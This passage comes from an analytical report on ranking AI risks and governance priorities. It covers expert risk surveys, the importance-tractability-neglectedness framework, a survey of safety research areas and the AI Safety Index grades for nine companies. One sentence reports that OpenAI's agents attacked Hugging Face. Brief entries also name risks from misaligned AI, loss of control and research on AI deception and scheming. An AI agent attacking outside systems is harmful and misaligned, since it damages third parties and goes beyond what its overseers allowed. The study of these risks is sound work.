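The experts also rated seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable each was to a risk and how responsible each was for dealing with it. AI users and affected members of the public got a median of 4 or 5 for vulnerability on nearly all the risks, but affected members of the public got only 2 or 3 for responsibility on most of them. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) got a median of 4 or 5 for responsibility. Providers of computing power and data got a median of 2 for vulnerability on most risks. Among 14 economic sectors, the experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable.

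Saeri and colleagues see a moral hazard in this pattern. A developer that slows down to work on safety bears the full loss of competitiveness, while most of the benefit goes to other people. They conclude that voluntary action will not be enough and that regulation, liability, compulsory insurance or disclosure rules could shift the cost of harm back to developers.

The responsibility ratings are harder to use than the vulnerability ratings because one number combines the actor's duty to act, its ability to act, and its part in causing the harm. A government can have a clear duty but few skilled staff. Some of the disagreement was moral. One panellist held users more responsible than the developers of general-purpose AI, comparing developers to knife makers, who could prevent stabbings only by selling blunt knives. Others held developers responsible because they design the models. More data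 would not settle that dispute, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, but it could settle many disputes about who is exposed.

The panel agreed most at the extremes. It reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference may come from how the team defined consensus. The main requirement was that at least 90% of answers fall within one point of the median, and the team also wanted most answers to be on the median itself. The second condition is easier to meet at the top of the scale, because a median of 5 means that at least half the panel chose 5.

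### Why mean severity is not expected harm

Expected harm is the sum of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Mean severity is calculated the same way, but with severity level numbers instead of amounts of harm. Suppose one risk is certain to cause level 3 harm, and another has an even chance of causing level 1 or level 5 harm. Both have a mean severity of 3. If the harm is loss of life, the first risk kills at most 99 people. The second has a 50% chance of killing more than a million, so its expected death toll is over 500,000, more than 5,000 times that of the first.

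The gap is so large because each step up the scale adds one to the level number but multiplies the anchors. The upper limit for financial loss rises a hundredfold at each step, from $10,000 at level 1 to $10 billion at level 4. Averaging the levels is therefore closer to averaging the number of zeros in the loss than to averaging the loss itself. It gives a small chance of an enormous loss far less weight than an expected-harm calculation would.

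This affects the published order. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both average 3.49, but their catastrophe probabilities are 21.5% and 16.6%, so competitive dynamics must have more points on level 4 or fewer on the lowest levels. A ranking by probability of catastrophe would move competitive dynamics from joint first to fourth and drop false information from the top five. The catastrophe probability for misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against human goals or values, fell by 8 percentage points to 9% under pragmatic mitigations, so it must have started at about 17%. That is well above the 12.8% for false information, which had the higher mean severity.

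The probability of catastrophe also doesn't measure expected harm, because Level 5 includes both an event that kills just over a million people and one that kills all eight billion. Two risks with the same 10% probability of catastrophe could therefore differ in expected deaths by a factor of about 8,000. Level 4 is also very wide, with physical anchors that run from about a hundred casualties to a million deaths. A reader who wanted expected deaths would have to assume a typical figure for each level, and that choice could decide which of two risks ranked higher. The distributions still contain more information than a single rating would, because they show how much of a high mean comes from the worst outcomes.

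### The same panel's other ordering

All 272 experts also chose up to three risks that most concerned them over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Loss of consensus reality (personalised misinformation that leaves people without a shared picture of the world) and dangerous capabilities each had 21.6%. Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five by mean severity but not among the top five concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th among the concerns and 20th by severity.

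Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have chosen risks outside their own field because those risks were prominent, or because they cared about harms the severity scale did not capture. The second explanation fits overreliance, which can weaken autonomy and social ties without reaching a threshold for deaths or financial losses. The two questions also measure different things, since a risk that every expert considered the fourth most worrying would get no votes, even though its average severity might be high.

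Disinformation and loss of consensus reality cover similar subjects, so listing them separately may also have split the vote, as in the earlier invented example of malicious use. If they were one entry, its share would be between 22.1% (if the same people chose both) and 43.7% (if nobody chose both). Any share above 26.8% would put it ahead of weapons and cyberattacks.

### Objections to the probabilities

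The 21.5% chance of catastrophe within five years is so high partly because the study's definition of catastrophe includes fairly modest losses. A loss of $100 billion qualifies, as do a million deaths, which equates one death with $100,000. The experts used the highest level that applied, so a risk needed to cross the threshold in only one of ten areas. The published question also doesn't specify whether losses accumulate over the five years. If they do, $20 billion a year is enough. One panellist wrote that pragmatic measures would struggle to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year.

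Saeri and colleagues accept that the anchors may not be equivalent. For example, permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. They adapted the best existing scales they could find and tested them on six experts, who thought aloud as they answered. They then raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. As a result, a $50 billion loss falls between "severe" and "catastrophic" and has no level. They decided against adding a sixth level because it would have increased the experts' workload for little gain in precision, and they think agreement on a better scale would need a separate Delphi study.

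The ten areas also leave out harm to AI systems and animals. This made it hard to rate AI welfare, one of the 24 risks. The team omitted it from the main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings to mean that it is unimportant.

The forecasting tournaments that Saeri and colleagues cite produced far lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, so even the highest is about a sixtieth of 21.5%. They reply that the tournaments used a much stricter definition, with a threshold of 800 million deaths in one case, and that their own results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This agreement is weak support, because the platform question they cite is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, and their own threshold for deaths is a thousand times higher. Agreement within a factor of ten would also be compatible with a figure of about 2% instead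 of 21.5%.

They concede that their panellists are not trained forecasters, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with strong forecasting records. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. The team chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. Different groups rated different risks, so a more anxious group could move its own subject up the ranking. If the same people had rated every risk, a shared tendency to worry might have raised all the numbers but left the order roughly intact.

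In a comment below Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo asks whether the probabilities would change if experts considered all sources of each risk. If they would barely change, he suggests, AI may just have become associated with dangers that already existed. For example, a major cyberattack in 2029 might well involve AI, since most software work will, but it might have been almost as likely without AI. Someone deciding how much to spend on AI governance needs to know how much risk AI adds, which would require a second estimate for a world with less AI.

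The description of pragmatic mitigations is also vague. One expert may have pictured voluntary testing and another a licensing regime, so the difference between the two scenarios reflects a mix of interpretations. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short because they thought a precise version, such as a share of GDP, would fix respondents' attention on a number whose practical meaning even specialists would not know. Their pilot testers took the phrase to mean realistic near-term measures, but the team admits that the brevity adds noise.

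Saeri and colleagues compare their estimates with official limits on risk. They write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and they cite American guidelines for dam safety. Engineers can check estimates for dams against past failures, but in a footnote the researchers describe their figures as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. They also warn that small changes in the anchors could move a risk across the 10% line. The figures are a reasonable argument for studying these risks more closely, but they cannot show that a particular risk has crossed a regulatory limit.

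### From a ranking of risks to a ranking of work

Even a perfect ranking of risks would not be enough to decide which work to fund. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would succeed, what they would cost or how tractable each risk was. They point out that a catastrophic risk nobody can reduce might call for halting some development or helping people adapt to the harm, while a moderate risk with an easy remedy might deserve funding first.

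The two scenarios give an ambiguous hint about tractability. The probability of catastrophe fell most for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (10 points each), weapons and cyberattacks (9) and misaligned AI (8). The experts may have considered these risks easier to reduce, or may have thought that work on them had already begun. Risks with high probabilities also had further to fall. The proportional reductions, which partly correct for this, were nearly 60% for competitive dynamics and between 40% and 50% for the other three. A funder who looked at the risk remaining after mitigation would choose environmental harm (12%) over competitive dynamics (7%), while one who looked at the reduction would probably do the opposite. Neither funder would know what the reduction costs or how much of it would happen without their money.

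Cox (2009) also points out, in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, that funding activities in order of priority until the money runs out can fail to produce the best set when their uncertain effects are correlated. Suppose a funder can afford two of three projects to prevent the same attack, and one success is enough. Projects A and B each have a 50% chance of success, but both depend on the same untested detection method, so they succeed or fail together. Project C has a 40% chance and uses an independent method. A funder working down a ranked list would choose A and B, with a 50% chance of preventing the attack. Choosing A and C would raise that chance to 70% (1 − 0.5 × 0.6), even though C is the least likely to succeed by itself.

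## Ranking interventions by importance, tractability and neglectedness

To choose between pieces of work, a funder needs to know how much good an extra dollar would do in each. Few people can guess that figure directly, so effective altruists break it into parts that are easier to estimate. According to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, Coefficient Giving created the first version. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, then made it into a formula with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford:

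good / extra dollar = (good / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources / extra dollar)

The fractions on the right are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours calls the first two "scale" and "solvability". The share of the problem solved is the denominator of importance and the numerator of tractability, so it cancels. The proportional increase in resources also cancels between tractability and neglectedness, which leaves good done per extra dollar.

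Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, presented the same formula as calculus in his 2016 talk *Prospecting for Gold*. If V is value, S the share of the problem solved and R the resources already at work, then:

dV/dR = dV/dS × dS/(dR/R) × 1/R

Neglectedness is one divided by the existing effort. An extra $100,000 is a 1% increase for a problem that already gets $10 million, but only 0.01% for one that gets $1 billion. Cotton-Barratt prefers the word "uncrowdedness", because some people use "neglected" to mean that a problem deserves more money.

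He calls the factorisation "mathematically trivial", and it holds for any problem because the terms cancel. People can still disagree about the numbers they put into it, or about whether another method would give a better estimate.

### Adding logarithmic scores

The quantities in the formula vary enormously. In 80,000 Hours' example, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on factory farming. The organisation therefore uses logarithmic scores, on which two extra points mean ten times as much. Because log(ABC) = log A + log B + log C, adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. Each scale's starting point doesn't matter, because it adds the same amount to every option's total.

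The following example compares two governance proposals. The dollar figures and percentages are invented, and the scores in brackets come from 80,000 Hours' scoring tables.

| | International agreement on frontier AI | Incident-reporting scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Value of full success | $1 trillion a year (10) | $100 billion a year (8) |
| Share of that value gained by doubling the effort | 1% (4) | 10% (6) |
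| Current spending | $100 million a year (6) | $1 million a year (10) |
| Total score | 20 | 24 |
| Return per extra dollar | $100 | $10,000 |

Doubling the effort on the agreement costs $100 million and gains 1% of $1 trillion, which is $10 billion, or $100 for each dollar spent. Doubling the effort on incident reporting also gains $10 billion, which is 10% of $100 billion, but it costs only $1 million, so the gain is $10,000 for each dollar. This return is a hundred times higher, which matches the difference of four points.

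The share can also stand for a probability. 80,000 Hours gives a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same score as solving a tenth of it for certain. The 1% for the agreement could therefore mean that doubling the effort would make a working treaty one percentage point more likely.

80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a ranking when the gap is four points or more, and treats a gap of three or less as close. In the example, revising a single guess is enough to make the ranking close. If doubling the effort on incident reporting would gain only 1% of its value, its total would fall to 22, two points ahead of the agreement.

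Multiplying these scores would be a mistake because they are logarithms. The products are 10 × 4 × 6 = 240 and 8 × 6 × 10 = 480, so a hundredfold advantage would look twofold. Logarithms exist only for positive numbers, so a proposal that would do harm on balance cannot be scored. A rater who is unsure whether a treaty would help or hurt has to average the good and bad outcomes before scoring it, and drop the proposal if the average is negative.

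### Estimating tractability

80,000 Hours considers tractability the hardest factor to score because it requires a forecast, while spending and staff numbers are facts about the present. In a 2014 post for the Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to estimate tractability for problems that someone might solve completely at an unknown cost.

Let z be the total spent on a problem so far. Suppose the cost of a solution is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 times z as between 10 and 100 times z. The chance that the next dollar solves the problem is then k/z, where k is a constant. If B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, that dollar's expected benefit is kB/z. B corresponds to importance, k to tractability and 1/z to neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt hadn't set out to reproduce the framework, and he took the match as some evidence that the framework was robust.

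The constant is k = p / ln(y/z), where z is today's total spending and p is the probability of success by the time total spending reaches y. A rater who sees an even chance of success before spending reaches 1,000 times today's total gets k = 0.5/6.9, or about 0.07. One who sees the same chance before spending reaches only 10 times today's total gets 0.5/2.3, or about 0.22. They disagree a hundredfold about y, but their tractability figures differ only threefold. Cotton-Barratt concluded that tractability, which involves the most guesswork, may matter less than the other factors. The exceptions are problems that are probably impossible to solve, like building a perpetual motion machine, or that nobody could solve soon, like sending people to other stars.

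For a quick estimate, he divides pB by the product of annual spending and ln(y/z). His example is nuclear fusion, with annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion and a 50% chance of success by the time cumulative spending reaches 100 times today's total. The result is 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22 of benefit per dollar.

The model suits research better than politics. If an election will decide whether a country signs a treaty, doubling the budget for treaty research may hardly change the odds, and the logarithm doesn't limit how wrong the model is. Tractability could then vary between governance proposals by much more than a factor of three. *Areas of endeavour* (Cotton-Barratt) extends the approach to whole areas made up of many separate problems, such as lobbying for a range of related policy changes. A funder who supports twenty bills depends less on any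 one election than a funder who supports one.

### Objections to the framework

Sometimes a problem is neglected because people have looked at it and found nothing useful to do. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which contributes to almost two-thirds of the world's ill health. Very few institutes study how to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. In AI governance, legislators may have ignored a proposal because their lawyers told them a court would strike it down.

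80,000 Hours agrees that neglect is a good sign only when the reasons for it are bad. One such reason is that other people don't care about those who would benefit. Someone who cares ten times as much as the average person about future generations should expect, by their own standards, to do about ten times as much good by working to help them. If the reasons are good, the rater is supposed to lower the tractability score to compensate.

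That correction has to be larger than it looks. Suppose two proposals would do equal good if they succeeded, but one gets $100,000 a year and the other $10 million. Their neglectedness scores are 12 and 8. If a dollar did as much good in both, doubling the smaller budget would achieve a hundredth as much as doubling the larger one, so the less-funded proposal should score four points lower on tractability. A rater who gives both the same tractability score is implying, perhaps without noticing, that a dollar does a hundred times as much good in the neglected one.

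Neglectedness raises the value of an extra dollar only if returns diminish. A comment on *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes a problem with a known total cost, such as a drug that takes $1 billion to create. If every dollar contributes equally, doubling a $10 million budget completes 1% of the work, while doubling a $100 million budget completes 10%. At the larger budget, the problem is a tenth as neglected but ten times as tractable, so an extra dollar is worth the same in both cases.

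Extra work on a problem often brings diminishing returns, because people tend to take the best opportunities first. Cotton-Barratt says that mass vaccination was probably the best buy in global health until the Gates Foundation funded much of it. He also points out that the first book on superintelligence mattered more than the 101st will. The first legal analysis of a bill probably also matters more than the tenth.

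Raters can also count neglectedness twice. Many people understand tractability as how much an extra $1 million would achieve, which already depends on how much others are spending. Suppose an extra $1 million would achieve twice as much in audits as in export controls, only because half as many people work on audits. A rater who doubles the tractability score for that reason, and then doubles the neglectedness score because the field is half the size, makes audits look four times as good. In 80,000 Hours' formula, tractability measures the effect of a proportional increase in resources, such as a doubling, so the size of the field counts only once. The organisation presents this as an advantage over its own informal version of the framework.

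Work that helps by accident can also be counted twice. Banks that improve their computer security may reduce the harm from AI-assisted fraud, although nobody counts this work as AI governance. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort when scoring neglectedness, and accounts for indirect work by lowering tractability, since others will already have tried many of the promising ideas. A rater who also lowers the neglectedness score because of the banks' work counts that work twice.

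Another objection is that political results often come all at once. Suppose a bill will pass only if its supporters spend at least $5 million, and they have $1 million. Doubling their budget would achieve nothing, so the formula gives the campaign no value, even though another $4 million would pass the law. But supporters rarely know the exact amount needed. If they think it's equally likely to be anywhere between $1 million and $11 million, each extra $1 million in that range adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, and the formula no longer values the campaign at zero. Cotton-Barratt's model also assumes that the solution arrives all at once at an unknown cost.

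This reply fails when people know roughly where the threshold is. A coalition three votes short of passing a law should compare the cost of winning those votes with the value of the law, rather than estimate the effect of the next dollar. The framework is also less reliable for tiny fields. 80,000 Hours believes that returns usually diminish, but concedes that they might increase at very small scales, where the next person makes everyone else more productive. Problems that only a handful of people work on get the highest neglectedness scores, so the assumption of diminishing returns is weakest where it affects the scores most. 80,000 Hours replies that early work in a new field has extra value because it reveals whether the problem is worth pursuing.

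*Evaluation Frameworks*, an essay on choosing causes, objects more generally that the three factors are only a proxy for what donors care about, the real effect of their money. 80,000 Hours accepts that people should compare the cost-effectiveness of past interventions directly if they have good data. It designed the framework for cases where such data is scarce. Its examples are political advocacy, original research and fields with no well-studied interventions, and all three apply to AI governance.

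### How 80,000 Hours ranks problems now

80,000 Hours no longer publishes scores, but in 2016 it rated risks from AI as over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, according to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. Its article on the framework says that the scores imply differences of up to 10,000-fold but that the true differences are smaller, partly because an extreme score may be a mistake.

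Arden, the organisation's website director, explained on the Effective Altruism Forum how it now makes the list without a formula or a vote. She surveys staff and outside advisers, discusses the results with colleagues, takes the previous list as her starting point and makes the final decision. She acknowledged that her own views are likely to have an "outsized influence". The organisation dropped the numerical scores because the rough estimates behind them weren't determining its views and gave a misleading impression of precision. As a result, readers can no longer change one score and see whether the order changes.

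80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* still ranks problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability. In spring 2026, loss of control over AI came first, followed by the use of AI to concentrate power and then engineered pandemics. Great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change ranked lower. The organisation is "pretty sure" the exact order is wrong in some ways. It has also stopped investigating problems unrelated to advanced AI, so its ratings of those problems will become less reliable over time.

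The list took its current form in June 2025. As 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains, the team added AI-enabled power grabs near the top and made nuclear weapons part of great power conflict. It also removed "meta" problems, such as improving how institutions make decisions, because they were hard to compare with the problems they are meant to help solve. Similarly, 80,000 Hours lists AI governance as a career path rather than a problem, so a reader can use the ranking to choose power concentration as a focus, but not to compare an audit law with a treaty.

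Splitting a problem makes each part look more neglected, as the example of malicious use showed, and the effect can be large for AI risks. 80,000 Hours says fewer than 10,000 people are working to reduce AI risks. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives around 1,000 for alignment and control, and only tens for many other AI risks. On the old scoring table, a field of 10,000 staff gets 4 points for neglectedness, a field of 1,000 gets 6 and a field of ten gets 10. A narrow risk can therefore score up to six points higher than AI risk as a whole, which represents a thousandfold difference in neglectedness. 80,000 Hours warns that "malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", and that someone with a motive could choose the definition that suits them.

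Cotton-Barratt distinguishes marginal priority, or where the next person or dollar should go, from absolute priority, or how much society should spend in total. A list like 80,000 Hours' ranks problems by marginal priority, so the problem at the top isn't necessarily the one that should get the most money. In Cotton-Barratt's example, a small deposit of gold is easy to dig up and a large one is harder. The first miner should go to the small deposit and the next ten to the large one. Likewise, climate change can deserve far more money in total than AI governance and still be a worse choice for one more donor. A government that sets whole budgets needs absolute priorities, which the list doesn't provide.

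### A survey of technical research

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has applied two of the three factors to technical work. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research, grouped in 20 categories. They drew most of the list from the research literature, revised it after talking to about 15 experts and piloted the questions. They invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 (about 10%) rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. The respondents made 546 assessments, or about five per area.

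Respondents chose categories that matched their expertise and rated their agreement with statements about the areas within them, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statement for importance was that resolving an area's core challenges and implementing the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The statement for tractability was that a targeted investment of about $10 million more in the area over the next two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements" on its underlying challenges.

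O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the mean importance of each area by its mean tractability to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. The top five were:

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
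| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The top-ranked area is forecasting which new abilities AI models will gain as they grow. Its importance score is based on three people, who all strongly agreed with the statement. One respondent worried that such research could also speed up the development of dual-use capabilities, offsetting the safety benefit. Respondents could express that concern on the scale only by giving a lower rating.

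Practical work generally ranked high. Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, while many of the lowest-ranked areas concern the theory of deep learning. The researchers recommended that funders with less than $10 million support independent evaluations of dangerous capabilities, tools for overseeing AI systems, and test environments in which several AI agents interact.

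They list the 15 areas with the highest products, although they say that the list contains only areas with a mean of at least 4.0 on both questions. Safety in multi-agent interactions, in 11th place, and the mechanisms and limits of reasoning in language models, in 12th, have tractability means of only 3.86 and 3.5. Two areas outside the list meet the cut-off on both questions. They are transparency and communication protocols between agents (4.0 and 4.25), in 16th place, and pluralistic value alignment (4.0 and 4.0), in 19th.

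The promise score multiplies two mean ratings of agreement, so it doesn't measure good per dollar, although the formulas look alike. A rater who strongly agrees answers 5, and could do so both for an area that might prevent 200 deaths and for one that might prevent human extinction. The highest promise score, 21.25, is less than five times the lowest, 4.67. The scale cannot represent a hundredfold difference in good per dollar, if one exists. The order also depends partly on multiplying the two means rather than combining them another way.

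The tractability scores also depend on the amount of money and the period specified in the question. Access control, which includes restricting who can reach a model's weights, scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. Supply chain security scored 4.57 and 3.00. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such work needs more money over more years, so these low tractability scores aren't a reason for a government with $200 million to spend to avoid it.

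O'Brien and colleagues left out neglectedness. The omission is defensible because the question about an additional $10 million already depends on how crowded an area is. An expert who believes that evaluations have all the money they can use should disagree with the statement, and a separate neglectedness score could count the same fact twice. But the answer then depends on how well the expert knows current funding. They call the top areas "undercapitalized relative to risk" without comparing how much each one receives. They also mention that Open Philanthropy had already made $25 million of grants for benchmarks of AI agents, more than twice the sum in the question.

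The choice of respondents may have led some areas to rank higher than others. The researchers mainly invited people who had written key papers in each area, and told them that the results would guide funders. Many respondents were therefore probably judging whether their own field deserved another $10 million. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues consider this a strong signal for funders, but respondents' enthusiasm for their own subjects would produce the same result. The researchers acknowledge the possible bias and say they could not check for it because the survey was anonymous.

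Averages also hide disagreement. The 16 people who rated work on detecting hidden capabilities gave similar answers. The 12 who rated verifiable and robust AI architectures disagreed more than the raters of any other area. That area ranked 45th, although some of the 12 must have rated it highly, since its mean importance was 3.92.

Another 29 areas went unranked only because too few suitable experts replied, which left each area with two or fewer ratings on at least one question. They include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Two of the accountability areas, auditing mechanisms and methods for limiting the concentration of power, are close to governance, and the second addresses a problem that 80,000 Hours places near the top of its list.

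O'Brien and colleagues deliberately excluded governance and policy work, and only 7% of the respondents who described their background named public policy or governance as their main field. The exclusion also affects the technical ratings. Respondents rated importance on the assumption that people would implement the solutions, and they rated tractability only for progress on the research. Nobody rated the chance that companies would adopt the results, which laws and standards are often supposed to influence. A technique could therefore have an excellent promise score and still achieve little because no company used it.

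### Surveys of governance work

The closest equivalent for governance is an older survey that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Rethink Priorities. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent it to 229 people it believed were knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, meaning one that gives great weight to the far future, and 107 replied. They said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals. They also described their overall plan for a good outcome from transformative AI, and estimated both the risk of an existential catastrophe and the date the technology would arrive.

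Asking people directly about funding avoids double counting, because they don't have to separate importance from tractability and neglectedness. But it doesn't show their reasons. Two people could both oppose funding a goal, one because they think it would do harm and the other because they think it already has enough money.

Rethink Priorities shares the summary of results only with people who request access, and its public announcement doesn't include a ranking. The survey came just before ChatGPT's release. In a comment on the announcement, a member of the team wrote that later events had opened new opportunities for policy, and that readers might find odd omissions in the list of goals. The survey is a useful record of what one community considered in 2022, but its ratings are too old to guide funding now.

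Schuett and colleagues' 2023 GovAI survey of safety practices received 51 replies to 92 invitations. Majorities supported nearly all 50 practices, which made the practices hard to rank. Reviewers for the Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research papers, objected that this agreement may reflect who was in the sample.

O'Brien and colleagues cite this survey to support their own finding that evaluations of dangerous capabilities are among the most promising research topics. But the two surveys asked different questions. Someone can believe that every AI company should test its models for dangerous capabilities and still think a foundation's next $10 million would do more elsewhere, for example because the companies can pay for the tests themselves.

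More recent surveys cover other topics, such as European priorities (the 2025 Delphi study) and risks (Saeri and colleagues). *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports on a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, with support from the Future of Life Institute. The survey is part of a project on how national security professionals think about AI timelines, thresholds and the probability of losing control of AI systems. Their answers could help a funder estimate importance, but the funder would still need to find out what each proposal would achieve with more money.

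Even views on the risks may quickly become outdated. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports on a survey that ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. The survey closed just before news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the respondents judged the risk of losing control without knowing about one of the most relevant incidents so far.

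## Grading AI companies

Some schemes rank the companies that build AI, to help regulators, investors, customers and campaigners decide which ones to watch or press for changes. A widely reported example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The fourth and latest edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies.

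### From evidence to grade

The institute chose the companies using a public leaderboard of AI models and evidence of continued investment in frontier systems. It also required at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no model in the leaderboard's top ten.

The institute then gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

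- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities and whether outsiders check them.
- Current Harms (9) covers safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4) covers companies' written policies for managing severe risks.
- Existential Safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4) covers company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
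- Information Sharing (10) covers disclosure, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

The evidence, which runs to 3 June 2026, consists of company documents, benchmark results, press reports and a 35-question survey that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts each reviewed the domains that matched their expertise and gave every company a letter grade in each of those domains. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where A is 4.0, B is 3.0 and F is 0. It averaged the reviewers' grades to get each company's domain scores, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

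| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | 0.88 (D−) |
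| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | 0.87 (D−) |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | 0.33 (F) |

The letters appear to be rounded down, since Anthropic's 2.66 is closer to a B− (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3). The scores are therefore more informative than the letters. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI had a score of 2.31 and a C+. Its score has since fallen by 0.03, and its grade in the table has dropped one step, although the text of the new edition still lists it as a C+.

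The ranks can also mislead. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth as its score went from 1.10 to 1.32. It would have come fourth even without improving, because the two companies that had been directly above it, xAI (1.17 to 0.65) and Z.ai (1.12 to 0.88), both fell below 1.10.

The Future of Life Institute explains most of this design. It set no fixed weights within a domain so that expert reviewers could emphasise what they considered most critical. It asked them to grade against absolute standards rather than rank the companies, so that expectations would not depend on a company's size or location. It chose indicators for which public evidence could distinguish the companies. It gave existential safety its own domain because leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. It acknowledges a tension between letting reviewers set their own weights and keeping the grades consistent.

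### The hidden weights

The index has no published weights, but it weights indicators implicitly because each domain counts for a sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators or ten. If reviewers give the indicators in a domain equal attention, each of the four on existential safety carries 1/24 of the total (4.2%) and each of the ten on information sharing carries 1/60 (1.7%). Adding an indicator also reduces the weight of the others in its domain. Current Harms grew from seven indicators to nine in the latest edition, so the share of each existing one fell from 1/42 to 1/54.

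Reviewers can weight the indicators differently and can count different ones for different companies. For example, military use is one of the two indicators added to Current Harms. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had all dropped earlier bans on military work, but the institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed the issue only for Anthropic.

The domain weights are easier to test, because anyone can convert the published letters to numbers and average them with different weights. The results are only approximate, because each letter covers a range of unpublished averages. An F can stand for anything from 0 to just under 0.7.

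Anthropic stays first under almost any weighting of the domains. No company has a higher letter grade than Anthropic in any domain. The institute says that OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, but both companies have a C+ there, so the lead must be smaller than 0.4 points. Even if the lead were 0.4 points, Risk Assessment would have to count for about 57% of the total for OpenAI to come first, assuming the other domains had equal weights.

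The middle of the table depends more on the weights. Suppose Current Harms has weight w and the other five domains share the remainder equally. Meta has 0.7 on Current Harms and averages 1.12 on the others, while Z.ai has 1.7 and 0.34. They draw level when

0.7w + 1.12(1 − w) = 1.7w + 0.34(1 − w)

which gives w = 0.44. Z.ai therefore passes Meta once Current Harms counts for about 44% of the total, and Alibaba Cloud does so at about 39%. A government worried mainly about harm to today's users might reasonably choose such a weight. Reviewers marked Meta down in this domain for its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding.

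If the weight on Current Harms is lowered instead, the letter grades put xAI ahead of Z.ai once that weight falls below about 10.5%. This estimate is poor, because the letters imply that Z.ai leads xAI by 0.12 with equal weights, while the published scores put the lead at 0.23. If the letters are rounded down from hidden averages, xAI can pass Z.ai only when the weight is below about 6%, and under some sets of averages that fit both the grades and the scores, it never passes. The same check puts the crossing point for Meta and Z.ai between about 37% and 49%, so that result is more reliable.

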